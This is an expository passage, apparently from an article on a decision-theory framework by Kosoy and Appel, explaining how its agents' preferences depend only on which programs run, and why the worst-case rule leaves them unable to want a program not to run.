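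The theory also restricts what an agent can value. Its preferences may depend only on which programs run and what they output, so a simulated tree is worth as much to it as a real one. More seriously, it can want a program to run but can't want one not to run, so it can't prefer a universe without some program that amounts to a person suffering. This is because a more detailed description of the universe might always reveal further programs, so the agent can never be certain that a given program isn't running. Under the worst-case rule, it then assumes that an unwanted program is running, whatever it does. Kosoy called this restriction the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework, and said that she and Appel didn't have a good understanding of it.
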